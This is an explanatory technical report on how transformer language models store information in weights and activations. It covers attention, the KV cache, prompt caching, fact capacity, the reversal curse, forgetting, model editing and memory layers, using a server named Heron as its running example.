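# Memory in transformer language models: weights, activations and the missing medium-term store

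## How a transformer stores and uses information

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Given a stretch of text, a transformer language model computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these words or fragments, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a chatbot's answer.

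The information behind those probabilities is in two places. Badger (2026) writes in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that, "with some slight oversimplification", a model's weights hold what it learned in training and its activations hold what it got from the present input. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and every user of the model shares them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from one particular input. Many researchers think models lack a store between the two, which a model could write to during a week's work with one user and still read after the original text is no longer in its input. Whether they are right depends on what the two existing stores can do, which is easiest to see by following a single token.

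### One token's path

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 tokens shared by English and German. As an example, this section follows the last token, "is", in the unfinished text "We renamed the server Heron. The server's name is".

The model looks up "is" in a table of weights that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. This step, called embedding, gives "is" the same vector in every text. In the original transformer, that vector had 512 entries. The model then added a second vector that encoded the token's position, because nothing else in the design represented word order.

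Next the vector goes up through a stack of layers. The original decoder, the half of the translation model that wrote the output, had six. A model of the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Each layer of a present-day language model has two parts. The attention part fetches information from other tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time and takes no notice of the rest:

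FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are weights. The first matrix widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max turns every negative number into zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 512. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats these feed-forward layers as the model's lasting memory for facts about the world. Attention and feed-forward layers both add their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so information from the embedding and lower layers can reach the top layer.

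After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that all the values are positive and add up to one. If the model has worked correctly, "Heron" gets most of the probability. The embedding of "is" contains nothing that could identify the name, so the name had to come from an earlier token, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens.

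### Attention, with numbers

In each layer, attention multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices and so gets three new vectors per token. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it can be found by, and the value for what it passes on when found. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and let d be the length of a key. Then the output of attention is

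softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For a single query this amounts to four steps. Take the dot product of the query with every key (multiply entry by entry and add up). Divide each result by √d. Run softmax over them to get weights that sum to one. Add up the values in those proportions. (These "weights" are activations, unfortunately: the field uses the word for both.)

The numbers in this example are invented, and we assume that only three tokens come before "is". Its query is (2, 0, 2, 0), so d = 4 and √d = 2.

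| Stored token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Share after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 1) |
| server | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 0) |
| Heron | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 2) |

The softmax column comes from e¹ ≈ 2.72, e⁰ = 1 and e³ ≈ 20.09, each divided by their sum, 23.80. The output is 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.844 × (4, 2), or about (3.42, 1.80), which is mostly the value of "Heron". Attention blends the values of all the items it can reach rather than picking one, so "server" gets about 4 per cent of the weight even though its dot product is zero.

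The key for "Heron" can match a query about a server, even though Heron is a bird's name, because the model computes that key from the vector at Heron's position. By the middle of the stack, this vector has been through several rounds of attention over "renamed" and "server", so the key can carry something like "new name of the server".

Dividing by √d keeps typical scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 2, 0 and 6, and "Heron" would take 98 per cent. That does no harm with four entries, but Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where a small change in the weights hardly changes the output, which gives training almost no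 information about how to adjust them.

A layer runs several attention computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads, with keys 64 numbers long, and used another matrix to merge their outputs. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero. The key and value of "Heron" therefore depend only on the text up to and including "Heron", so the model can compute them once and keep them.

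*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides direct evidence that models use facts from a prompt in this way. The researchers gave 11 open-weight models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and recorded the activations. They then overwrote the vectors at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another prompt, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. Models able to do the task now answered as if Eve had Beth's place in the family, with Alice as her mother. The researchers also altered a sparse set of key-value pairs, which changed the answers predictably and produced what they call "false memories". They did not change any weights, so the activations store the facts that a model has only just read.

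### How training writes the weights

The embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the feed-forward matrices all consist of weights, and all of them start out as more or less random numbers. Training shows the model a piece of text, lets it predict each next token, and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. Then it works out the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight w moves a small step the other way,

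w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Vaswani and colleagues used a refinement named Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight in the light of earlier gradients, and took 100,000 steps for their smaller model, each on a batch of roughly 25,000 tokens in the source language and as many in the target language. One sentence in one batch therefore nudges a great many weights by a tiny amount. It is a slow way to write anything down.

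Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is computed from the same loss, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss is measured in bits per token, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average. Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next. The losses are 1 bit and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had split its probability equally among four tokens, including the right one, at each position.

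After training ends, ordinary use does not change a model's weights, though developers can train it further and release a new version. The knowledge cutoffs that developers publish reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the company's strongest public model. A conversation in December does not change that model for the user who had it or for anyone else.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

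A model serves a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and each attention layer saves every token's key and value in a store called the KV cache. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes filling this cache as the real purpose of prefill, since the later steps depend on it. During decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each attention layer compares the newest token's query with every key in the cache, blends the values accordingly, and adds the token's own key and value to the cache for the next step.

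Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire text for every new token. With it, the model still has to reread the cached keys and values for each new token. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, count TS + T(T − 1)/2 reads of a cached position for a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100 therefore require 104,950 reads. The cache also grows in proportion to the text, up to tens of gigabytes for one long request.

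After an answer is complete, serving engines often keep the request's cache in case another request begins with the same text. *PrefillOnly* (2025) describes this practice, though Zhong and colleagues still give the traditional account, in which the serving software discards the cache. Commercial providers sell this reuse as prompt caching. OpenAI keeps entries for its newer models for at least 30 minutes, or for at least 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic keeps entries for a minimum of either five minutes or one hour and deletes them soon afterwards, according to its *Prompt caching*.

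A saved cache helps only if a new request begins with exactly the same text, so somebody has to send that text again. Caching saves the provider computation and the customer money, but it isn't the missing medium-term store, because it gives the model no information it would not otherwise have had. Cached text also takes up as much room in the context window as any other text, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Li and colleagues sorted more than thirty cache-management systems by how long they try to keep a cache useful, and found none designed mainly to keep it for one user's session. They add that chat services do hold caches from turn to turn, but that no system they surveyed specifies how much a session may keep or which session loses its cache first.

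A chat is continuous because the application sends the whole conversation again at every turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains, and the model processes it as one long prompt. This works until the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can attend to at once, including its own answer. The window is one million tokens for Anthropic's current flagship models. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, and Google's *Long context* gives a million or more for many Gemini models. If the prompt alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API returns an error, while chat products may drop the oldest text first.

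### A server named Heron

The rest of this report uses the following example as a test. On Monday, a user tells a model with a one-million-token context window, "We renamed the server Heron." They keep working together, going through another three million tokens of code, log files and test results. On Thursday, the user asks for the server's name.

When a standard transformer computes its reply, it can get the name only from its weights or from the keys and values that attention can reach at that moment. The model can answer on Thursday only if the name is in one of those places then, no matter how well it handled the name on Monday.

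Monday's sentence would still fit in a larger context window, such as the ten million tokens Meta advertises for Llama 4 Scout, but a longer project would exceed that limit too. AI Central's *The million token models* also reports that the model's recall gets worse beyond one million tokens.

| | Weights | Activations, including the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| When does the model's software write them? | During training, by gradient descent | During use, as the model processes each token |
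| How long do they last? | Until the developer trains the model further or replaces it | Usually until the request ends; prompt caching can keep the keys and values for minutes or hours |
| Who shares them? | Every user of the model | One request, or several that open with identical text |

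## Long-term memory in the weights

Nobody trains the model between Monday and Thursday, so the name Heron can't be in its weights. A developer could in principle train the model overnight on Monday's conversation, but whether that would help depends on how weights store facts and what it takes to add one.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, left out the two bias terms of the feed-forward layer and wrote it as

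FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where f is the layer's max function. Each row of K is a key, and the row of V with the same number is its value. The layer takes the dot product of the token's vector x with every key, drops the negative results, and adds up the values in proportion to what remains. That is almost attention. The proportions need not add up to one, since there is no softmax, and the keys and values are weights, so they are the same for every text.

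Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the largest dot products and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched wording, and keys in higher layers mostly matched topics.

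The values were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers, the two tokens almost never matched. Above them the agreement rose to only 3.5 per cent, though a random guess would match 0.0004 per cent of the time. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's keys. In at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value, so a fact is usually spread over many rows.

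A calculation by Zhong and colleagues suggests why. If keys were random vectors of length d, reading one of N stored values through a feed-forward layer would add noise with N/(2d) times the signal's power. For 4,096 keys of length 1,024, that ratio is 2. The exponential in attention would reduce the ratio almost to zero. Trained keys are not random, but attention is clearly better than a feed-forward layer at picking out one item.

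Interpretability researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra network is worth adding. One annotator, who did not know where each feature came from, sorted 50 feed-forward features and 50 autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The annotator found a recognisable concept in eight of the feed-forward features and nine of the autoencoder features, and could not interpret 36 and 35 of them respectively. In an automatic test, a language model described each feature in words and then predicted where it would be active. The feed-forward features scored 0.71 and the autoencoder features 0.78, but a model with random weights scored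 0.68, so the difference means little.

This is much less tidy than the 2020 result, partly because Geva and colleagues counted a pattern even if it occurred in only three of 25 passages. The key-value description is mathematically exact, but a person can't easily use it to look up what is stored in the weights.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity using invented people. Their program gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. The information content is therefore known exactly, because a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

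| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

They trained models of between one million and 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of up to ten million such people, and calculated how many bits each model had learned from its loss on the names and attributes. When the training text stated every fact 1,000 times, capacity came to about 2 bits per parameter at every size, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 statements of each fact, it was about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Attention's weight matrices can evidently store facts too, though they learn them more slowly. Models with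 no feed-forward layers still reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 statements of each fact, but after 100 their capacity was lower than that of models with those layers by a factor of more than 1.5.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and every sequence 704. Random text has no general patterns to learn, so if a model allows a sequence to be encoded in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from memorisation. The researchers added sequences until the total saving stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 sequences or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all model sizes was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8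 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage per weight increased capacity only slightly.

Neither 2 nor 3.6 is likely to be a universal constant. The number depends on what the model has to store and on how researchers measure capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and got about 0.8. But all three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

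Taking the figures of Allen-Zhu and Li and dividing by 47.6 bits gives the number of invented people whose details would fit, if we ignore the cost of storing their names:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 statements per fact | 2 | 294 million people | 2.9 billion people |
| 100 statements per fact | 1 | 147 million people | 1.5 billion people |
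| 1,000 statements, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 103 million people | 1.0 billion people |

Five facts and a pronoun for each of 2.9 billion people add up to more than 14 billion facts. These figures are upper limits, extrapolated from much smaller models. A real model also needs weights for grammar, code and reasoning, and it learns from messier text. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, capacity for facts stated 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced that loss to a factor of two.

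Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models in actual use with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models, the score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points. This is consistent with capacity growing in proportion to size, because most facts are rare and a model must store increasingly obscure ones to gain each further point. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token.

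Room, then, is not what keeps Heron out. One name out of 100,000 equally likely ones takes 17 bits, or eight or nine parameters.

### How often a model must see a fact

Storing a fact in the weights is difficult because the model usually has to see it many times. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text to make a corpus of a billion tokens, which mentioned each person between 1 and 256 times. Their models, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned a fact from eight mentions or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between roughly 10 and 100 mentions. Lu and Zhang describe this with a simple model in which each mention changes the weights a little and recall begins once the total change passes a threshold.

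Perplexity can hide poor recall of rare facts because frequent facts dominate the average. In the same experiment, training with 4-bit arithmetic raised the validation loss by only 2 per cent, but the models needed 1.5 times as many mentions of a fact to reach the same recall.

The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact varies between experiments. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Their accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 mentions and levelled off near 1,000. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned some facts that occurred only one to ten times in its training text, but lost some that occurred more than a thousand times. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that helps to explain this. Researchers inserted fictional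 facts into a training run and found that each mention slightly raised a fact's probability, but the gain decayed unless the fact was mentioned again.

The user told the model about Heron once.

### The reversal curse

A model may recall even a well-learned fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of texts) on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave a model the description and let it supply the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

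The key-value picture helps explain this. Training on that sentence adjusts keys that match "Daphne Barrington" and values that favour the film. It doesn't train the reverse association, from the film to the director, because the name comes before the title, so the model never has to predict the name from the title.

Training on more text does not fix this by itself. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the failure persists after trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many occur in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names left intact. The training objective also matters. On one reversed task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Meta's Llama scored 0 per cent, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks,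 scored about 80 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign that such remedies give a model a single fact it can use in both directions. Reversal worked only when training had required the model to predict the name itself, and the models' internal vectors appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. However, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that regularising the training data is enough to break the curse in an ordinary left-to-right model. For now, a developer who wants the weights to answer both "What is the server's name?" and "What is Heron?" should train on both directions.

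### Adding one fact and losing others

Fine-tuning can store a single fact in the weights much faster than ordinary training does, because every step trains on that fact. But training on the next fact can disrupt what the network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, one at a time on twenty invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly with repeated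 statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. On a second set of facts, it scored 3 and 37 per cent. The original model scored 91 per cent when the fact was in the prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

In a follow-up, the researchers wrote one fact into the weights and then ten more. The model still answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about the first fact when the later ten came as varied examples, but only 8 or 9 per cent when they came as repeated statements. How carefully the researchers had written the first fact made almost no difference. A user therefore could not protect Heron by teaching it well, because whether the model remembered it would depend on how somebody taught the model other things later.

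The model retained traces of the facts it had forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts from the repeated-statement version on which the model now failed every question. Writing such a fact had raised the log-probability of its statement, and typically 69 per cent of that gain remained. Over two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Teaching the model twenty invented facts through varied examples also lowered its score on 100 unrelated test items from 81 to 62 per cent.

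The exact figures warrant caution because most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned. Repeated statements also moved the weights further than varied examples did, so variety may not fully explain the results.

Model editing is an attempt to be more surgical, by changing one fact and leaving the rest alone. O'Neill and colleagues trace one branch of it to work by Kevin Meng and others in 2022 and 2023, who add to a feed-forward matrix a second matrix built from just two vectors. The simplest version shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Let m = f(xKᵀ) be the coefficients that the layer computes for "The server's name is", so that its output is mV, and let v* be the output that would lead to "Heron". Replace V with

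V′ = V + mᵀ(v* − mV)/(m·m)

and the layer now returns exactly v* for this input. One calculation has done the work of hundreds of mentions. But another input, with coefficients n, gets a new output too:

nV′ = nV + (n·m)/(m·m) × (v* − mV)

If n·m is a fifth of m·m, a fifth of the Heron correction leaks into an answer about something else. The leak is zero only when the two inputs share no active keys, which must be rare if each input activates 10 to 50 per cent of the keys. One leak may be harmless, but a week of work could produce thousands.

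Published editing methods are designed to limit how much an update changes the model's responses to other inputs. Some methods for long series of edits freeze the original weights and store the changes in an added component. Old facts can still survive an edit. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which masking fewer than 10 per cent of the edited weights undid more than 70 per cent of the edits.

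### One set of weights for every user

Even if all this worked perfectly, the provider would still have a problem, because another customer has a server called Osprey. Both customers send the question "What is the server's name?" to the same weights, and nothing in the weights depends on who is asking.

Other people might also be able to get the answer. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Training hard on one customer's few documents is much closer to the small-dataset case. If forgotten facts leave as much behind as O'Neill and colleagues found, the provider also couldn't easily remove the name afterwards.

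Giving each customer a private copy of the whole model would avoid the mixing, but a copy with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Some designs instead give each session its own small set of weights to update.

### Parameters that the model looks up

An ordinary feed-forward layer compares x with all its keys, so doubling the number of keys doubles the computation. Several designs avoid this by reading only a few rows of a very large table.

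Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook proposed product-key memory in 2019. Its trick is to build about a million keys out of 2,048 half-keys, in two sets of 1,024. Any half-key from the first set joined to any from the second makes a full key, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 of them, each with a value of its own. To find the best 32 keys for a query, the layer

1. cuts the query into two halves,
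2. scores each half against its own set of 1,024 half-keys and keeps the best 32 from each,
3. adds up the scores of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs and keeps the best 32, and
4. blends the values of those 32, using a softmax over their scores.

The search finds the exact top 32 pairs, ties aside. If a half-key is not among the best 32 in its set, any pair containing it scores lower than the 32 pairs that combine its partner with a better half-key, so it cannot be in the overall top 32. Memory layers replace some feed-forward layers with tables of this kind, and Meta scaled them up to 128 billion parameters in 2024.

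Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, retrieves memories without comparing keys. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the version the company now uses, in a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. At two points in the network, Engram takes the last two, three and four tokens of the text and puts each group through eight hash functions, fixed formulas that each convert the group into a row number. Each row number selects 256 trained numbers from a table of about 16 million rows. Different phrases can map to the same row, but the tables differ in size, so two phrases that collide in one will seldom collide in all eight. A gate then compares the retrieved numbers with the token's current vector and reduces their contribution if they do not fit the context.

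The design has 2 places × 3 group lengths × 8 tables × 16 million rows × 256 numbers per row, or about 196 billion parameters. For each token, the model reads 48 rows, or 12,288 parameters. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the software can work them out in advance, whereas a product-key layer has to compute its query first. The software can therefore fetch the rows ahead of time from the machine's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on the AI chip.

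All of these methods enlarge long-term memory, but none of them lets the model store what a user tells it. When the user types "the server Heron", the hash functions point to rows in Engram's tables, but those rows hold whatever training left there, perhaps from a different phrase. Like other weights, they don't change during use.

In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) turn each token's vector into the address of a table cell. Earlier designs used addresses in much the same way to read trained weights, but this model fills the cells with values from the text it is reading.

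## Short-term memory in the activations

On Monday the model can easily recall Heron. An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values for the user's sentence in its KV cache while the sentence is in the context window, because later text adds entries without overwriting existing ones. In principle, a transformer can therefore repeat what it has read word for word, and even small, old models do this.

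### Recalling a list of nouns

In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) adapted a test from research on human memory. They gave language models short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list contained either the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or new nouns. They computed the surprisal of each noun, meaning its loss in bits, then divided the average for the second list by the average for the first, leaving out the first noun of each list.

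They ran the test on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens, and on a 12-layer transformer that they had trained themselves on a much smaller corpus of Wikipedia text. The results for lists of ten nouns were:

| Second list | Surprisal relative to first list, GPT-2 | Same, Wikipedia-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
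| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

If a noun has a surprisal of 12 bits the first time, the model gave it a probability of 1 in 4,096. At 2 per cent of that surprisal, or 0.24 bits, the probability is about 85 per cent. The 58 per cent figure for reordered lists indicates that GPT-2 had also stored the order and predicted that it would repeat.

Human recall gets worse as a list gets longer, but GPT-2 recalled lists of three and ten nouns about equally well. Its recall also hardly changed as the story between the lists grew from 26 tokens to 435.

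This memory depends on training as well as architecture. A transformer with random weights showed no recall. When the researchers shuffled the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices, surprisal on a repeated list of related nouns rose from 3 to 90 per cent of its value on the first reading, and the model no longer distinguished the old order from a new one. The model has to learn queries and keys that find the right entries, and the table suggests that this takes a lot of text.

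The researchers also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that carries what it has read forward in a fixed-size state. It had more parameters than GPT-2, and its perplexity was close to that of the Wikipedia-trained transformer. Yet with 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by only about 5 per cent, and only if the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. The LSTM had retained the general meaning of the list but not the specific words.

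### How attention copies a sequence

Armeni and colleagues point to a mechanism that Catherine Olsson and others described in the same year, the induction head. This is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Take the list "county, muscle, vapor" and ignore the commas. The copying works in three steps:

1. In a lower layer, one head attends from each token to the token just before it and adds a trace of that token to the vector. The vector at "vapor" now also carries the information "preceded by muscle".
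2. In a higher layer, the induction head computes its keys from these enriched vectors, so the key at "vapor" matches a query about "muscle".
3. When the model reaches "muscle" in the second list, its query matches that key. The head passes on the value stored at "vapor", which raises the probability of "vapor" as the next token.

The second head uses the output of the first, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. It can copy an arbitrary list after one reading because it doesn't depend on these particular nouns having appeared together in training. Two layers are not always enough, however. In the models that Armeni and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, sensitivity to order was absent with three layers but appeared with six and twelve.

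A head that could only copy would be of limited use in answering "What is the server's name?", because the question does not repeat the earlier sentence, "We renamed the server Heron". But Olsson's group found that heads that had learned to copy also took part in looser matching, for example in translation, where the earlier passage and the current one have no words in common.

### What a token costs to remember

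The price of word-for-word recall is space. For a standard transformer, the cache needs

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. The number of key-value heads can be smaller than the number of query heads, because many models let several query heads share one set of keys and values.

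DeepSeek-V1, the company's first large language model, had 95 layers with 8 key-value heads each, of dimension 128, and stored each number in 2 bytes. Its key-value cache therefore took 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens would take 389 gigabytes, nearly three times as much as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, although V1's context window was far too short to hold that many tokens.

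This takes far more space than the text itself needs. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, or slightly more than 2 bytes. The rest of the space holds what the model has inferred about the token, layer by layer, such as the fact that "Heron" here refers to a server.

For its current model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a figure of 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million. The published configuration accounts for every byte. The model has 40 layers, and the first two read only the latest 128 tokens. The other 38 also read a cache that covers the whole text, but most of them do not write one:

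- The next 18 layers form three groups of six. In each group, one layer writes a cache and the other five reuse it. These caches merge every two tokens into one entry, so the three groups store 3 × ½ = 1.5 entries per token.
- The last 20 layers all share a single cache with one entry per token.

That makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry is a vector of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value for all 64 query heads. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had already used this design. The vector takes 288 bytes, at 4 bits per number plus one byte for every 16 numbers to record their scale. For each entry, the model also keeps a shorter key of 128 numbers, which it uses only to choose which entries to read. This key takes another 68 bytes, assuming one scale byte for every 32 numbers, as in the standard 4-bit format. The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token.

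The same arithmetic shows which changes saved the space:

| | DeepSeek-V1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that read the whole text | 95 | 38 | 2.5 times |
| Layers per stored cache, on average | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 times |
| Tokens per entry, on average | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 times |
| Numbers per entry | 2,048 | 640 | 3.2 times |
| Bytes per number | 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Bytes per token | 389,120 | 890 | 437 times |

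Sharing caches between layers saved the most memory. Storing numbers less precisely reduced memory use by less than a factor of four.

The 890 bytes exclude the separate, more precise entries that every layer keeps for the latest 128 tokens. These entries total about 3 megabytes and do not grow with the text.

### Keeping a cache for days

A cache of this size is small enough to store. DeepSeek writes the whole-text part to solid-state drives, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a guaranteed lifetime of at least 72 hours. Monday to Thursday is 72 hours, so the keys and values for Heron could still be on disk when the user asks for the name. However, DeepSeek promises its customers only a best-effort service, which clears unused caches after a few hours to a few days, according to its *Context Caching*.

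The entries for the latest 128 tokens are useful only while a session is active, but in DeepSeek-V4 they filled nearly half of the long-term cache. The newer system keeps them in the servers' ordinary memory for a few minutes and recomputes them if they are gone. Recomputing them exactly would mean reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer, since each layer's entries depend on the 128 before them in the layer below. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens in total and accepts slightly wrong entries. In its tests, answer quality hardly dropped. Dropping these entries from the disks and shrinking the rest to a quarter of their size cut long-term storage to about an eighth of what the previous model needed.

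Caching lowers the price customers pay for repeated input. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new input to Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for input read from a cache. An application that resends a conversation of nearly a million tokens at every turn therefore pays a fortieth of the full price for the part already cached. Writing entries to the cache costs more than new input, at $10 or $16 per million tokens depending on how long they last, so the saving depends on how often the application reuses them.

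### Why one changed word spoils the cache

A saved cache can be reused only for a prompt with an identical beginning, because most of a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. From the second layer up, keys and values are computed from a vector that already includes what attention fetched from earlier tokens. If the user edits Monday's message from "Heron" to "Osprey", those keys and values change for all the text after that word, including log files that never mention the server. The keys and values of text before the edit stay the same, because tokens don't attend to later ones.

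The providers' rules follow from this. Anthropic requires images to match as well as text. Tool definitions come first in its prompts, so rewording one tool description invalidates the entire cache. In DeepSeek's example, one request consists of passages A and B, and the next consists of A and C. The second request gets nothing from the cache because the system has stored A and B only as a unit. The system then detects the shared beginning and saves A separately, so a third request that starts with A can use it.

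These rules limit cache reuse most in long sessions. By Thursday the conversation has outgrown the context window, so the application has had to drop or summarise Monday's messages. Because the prompt now begins differently, the software can't reuse the cache even for Wednesday's log files, although their text hasn't changed. OpenAI warns developers that summarising or truncating a conversation can reset cache reuse. The entries for Heron may well still be on disk, but no request will match them.

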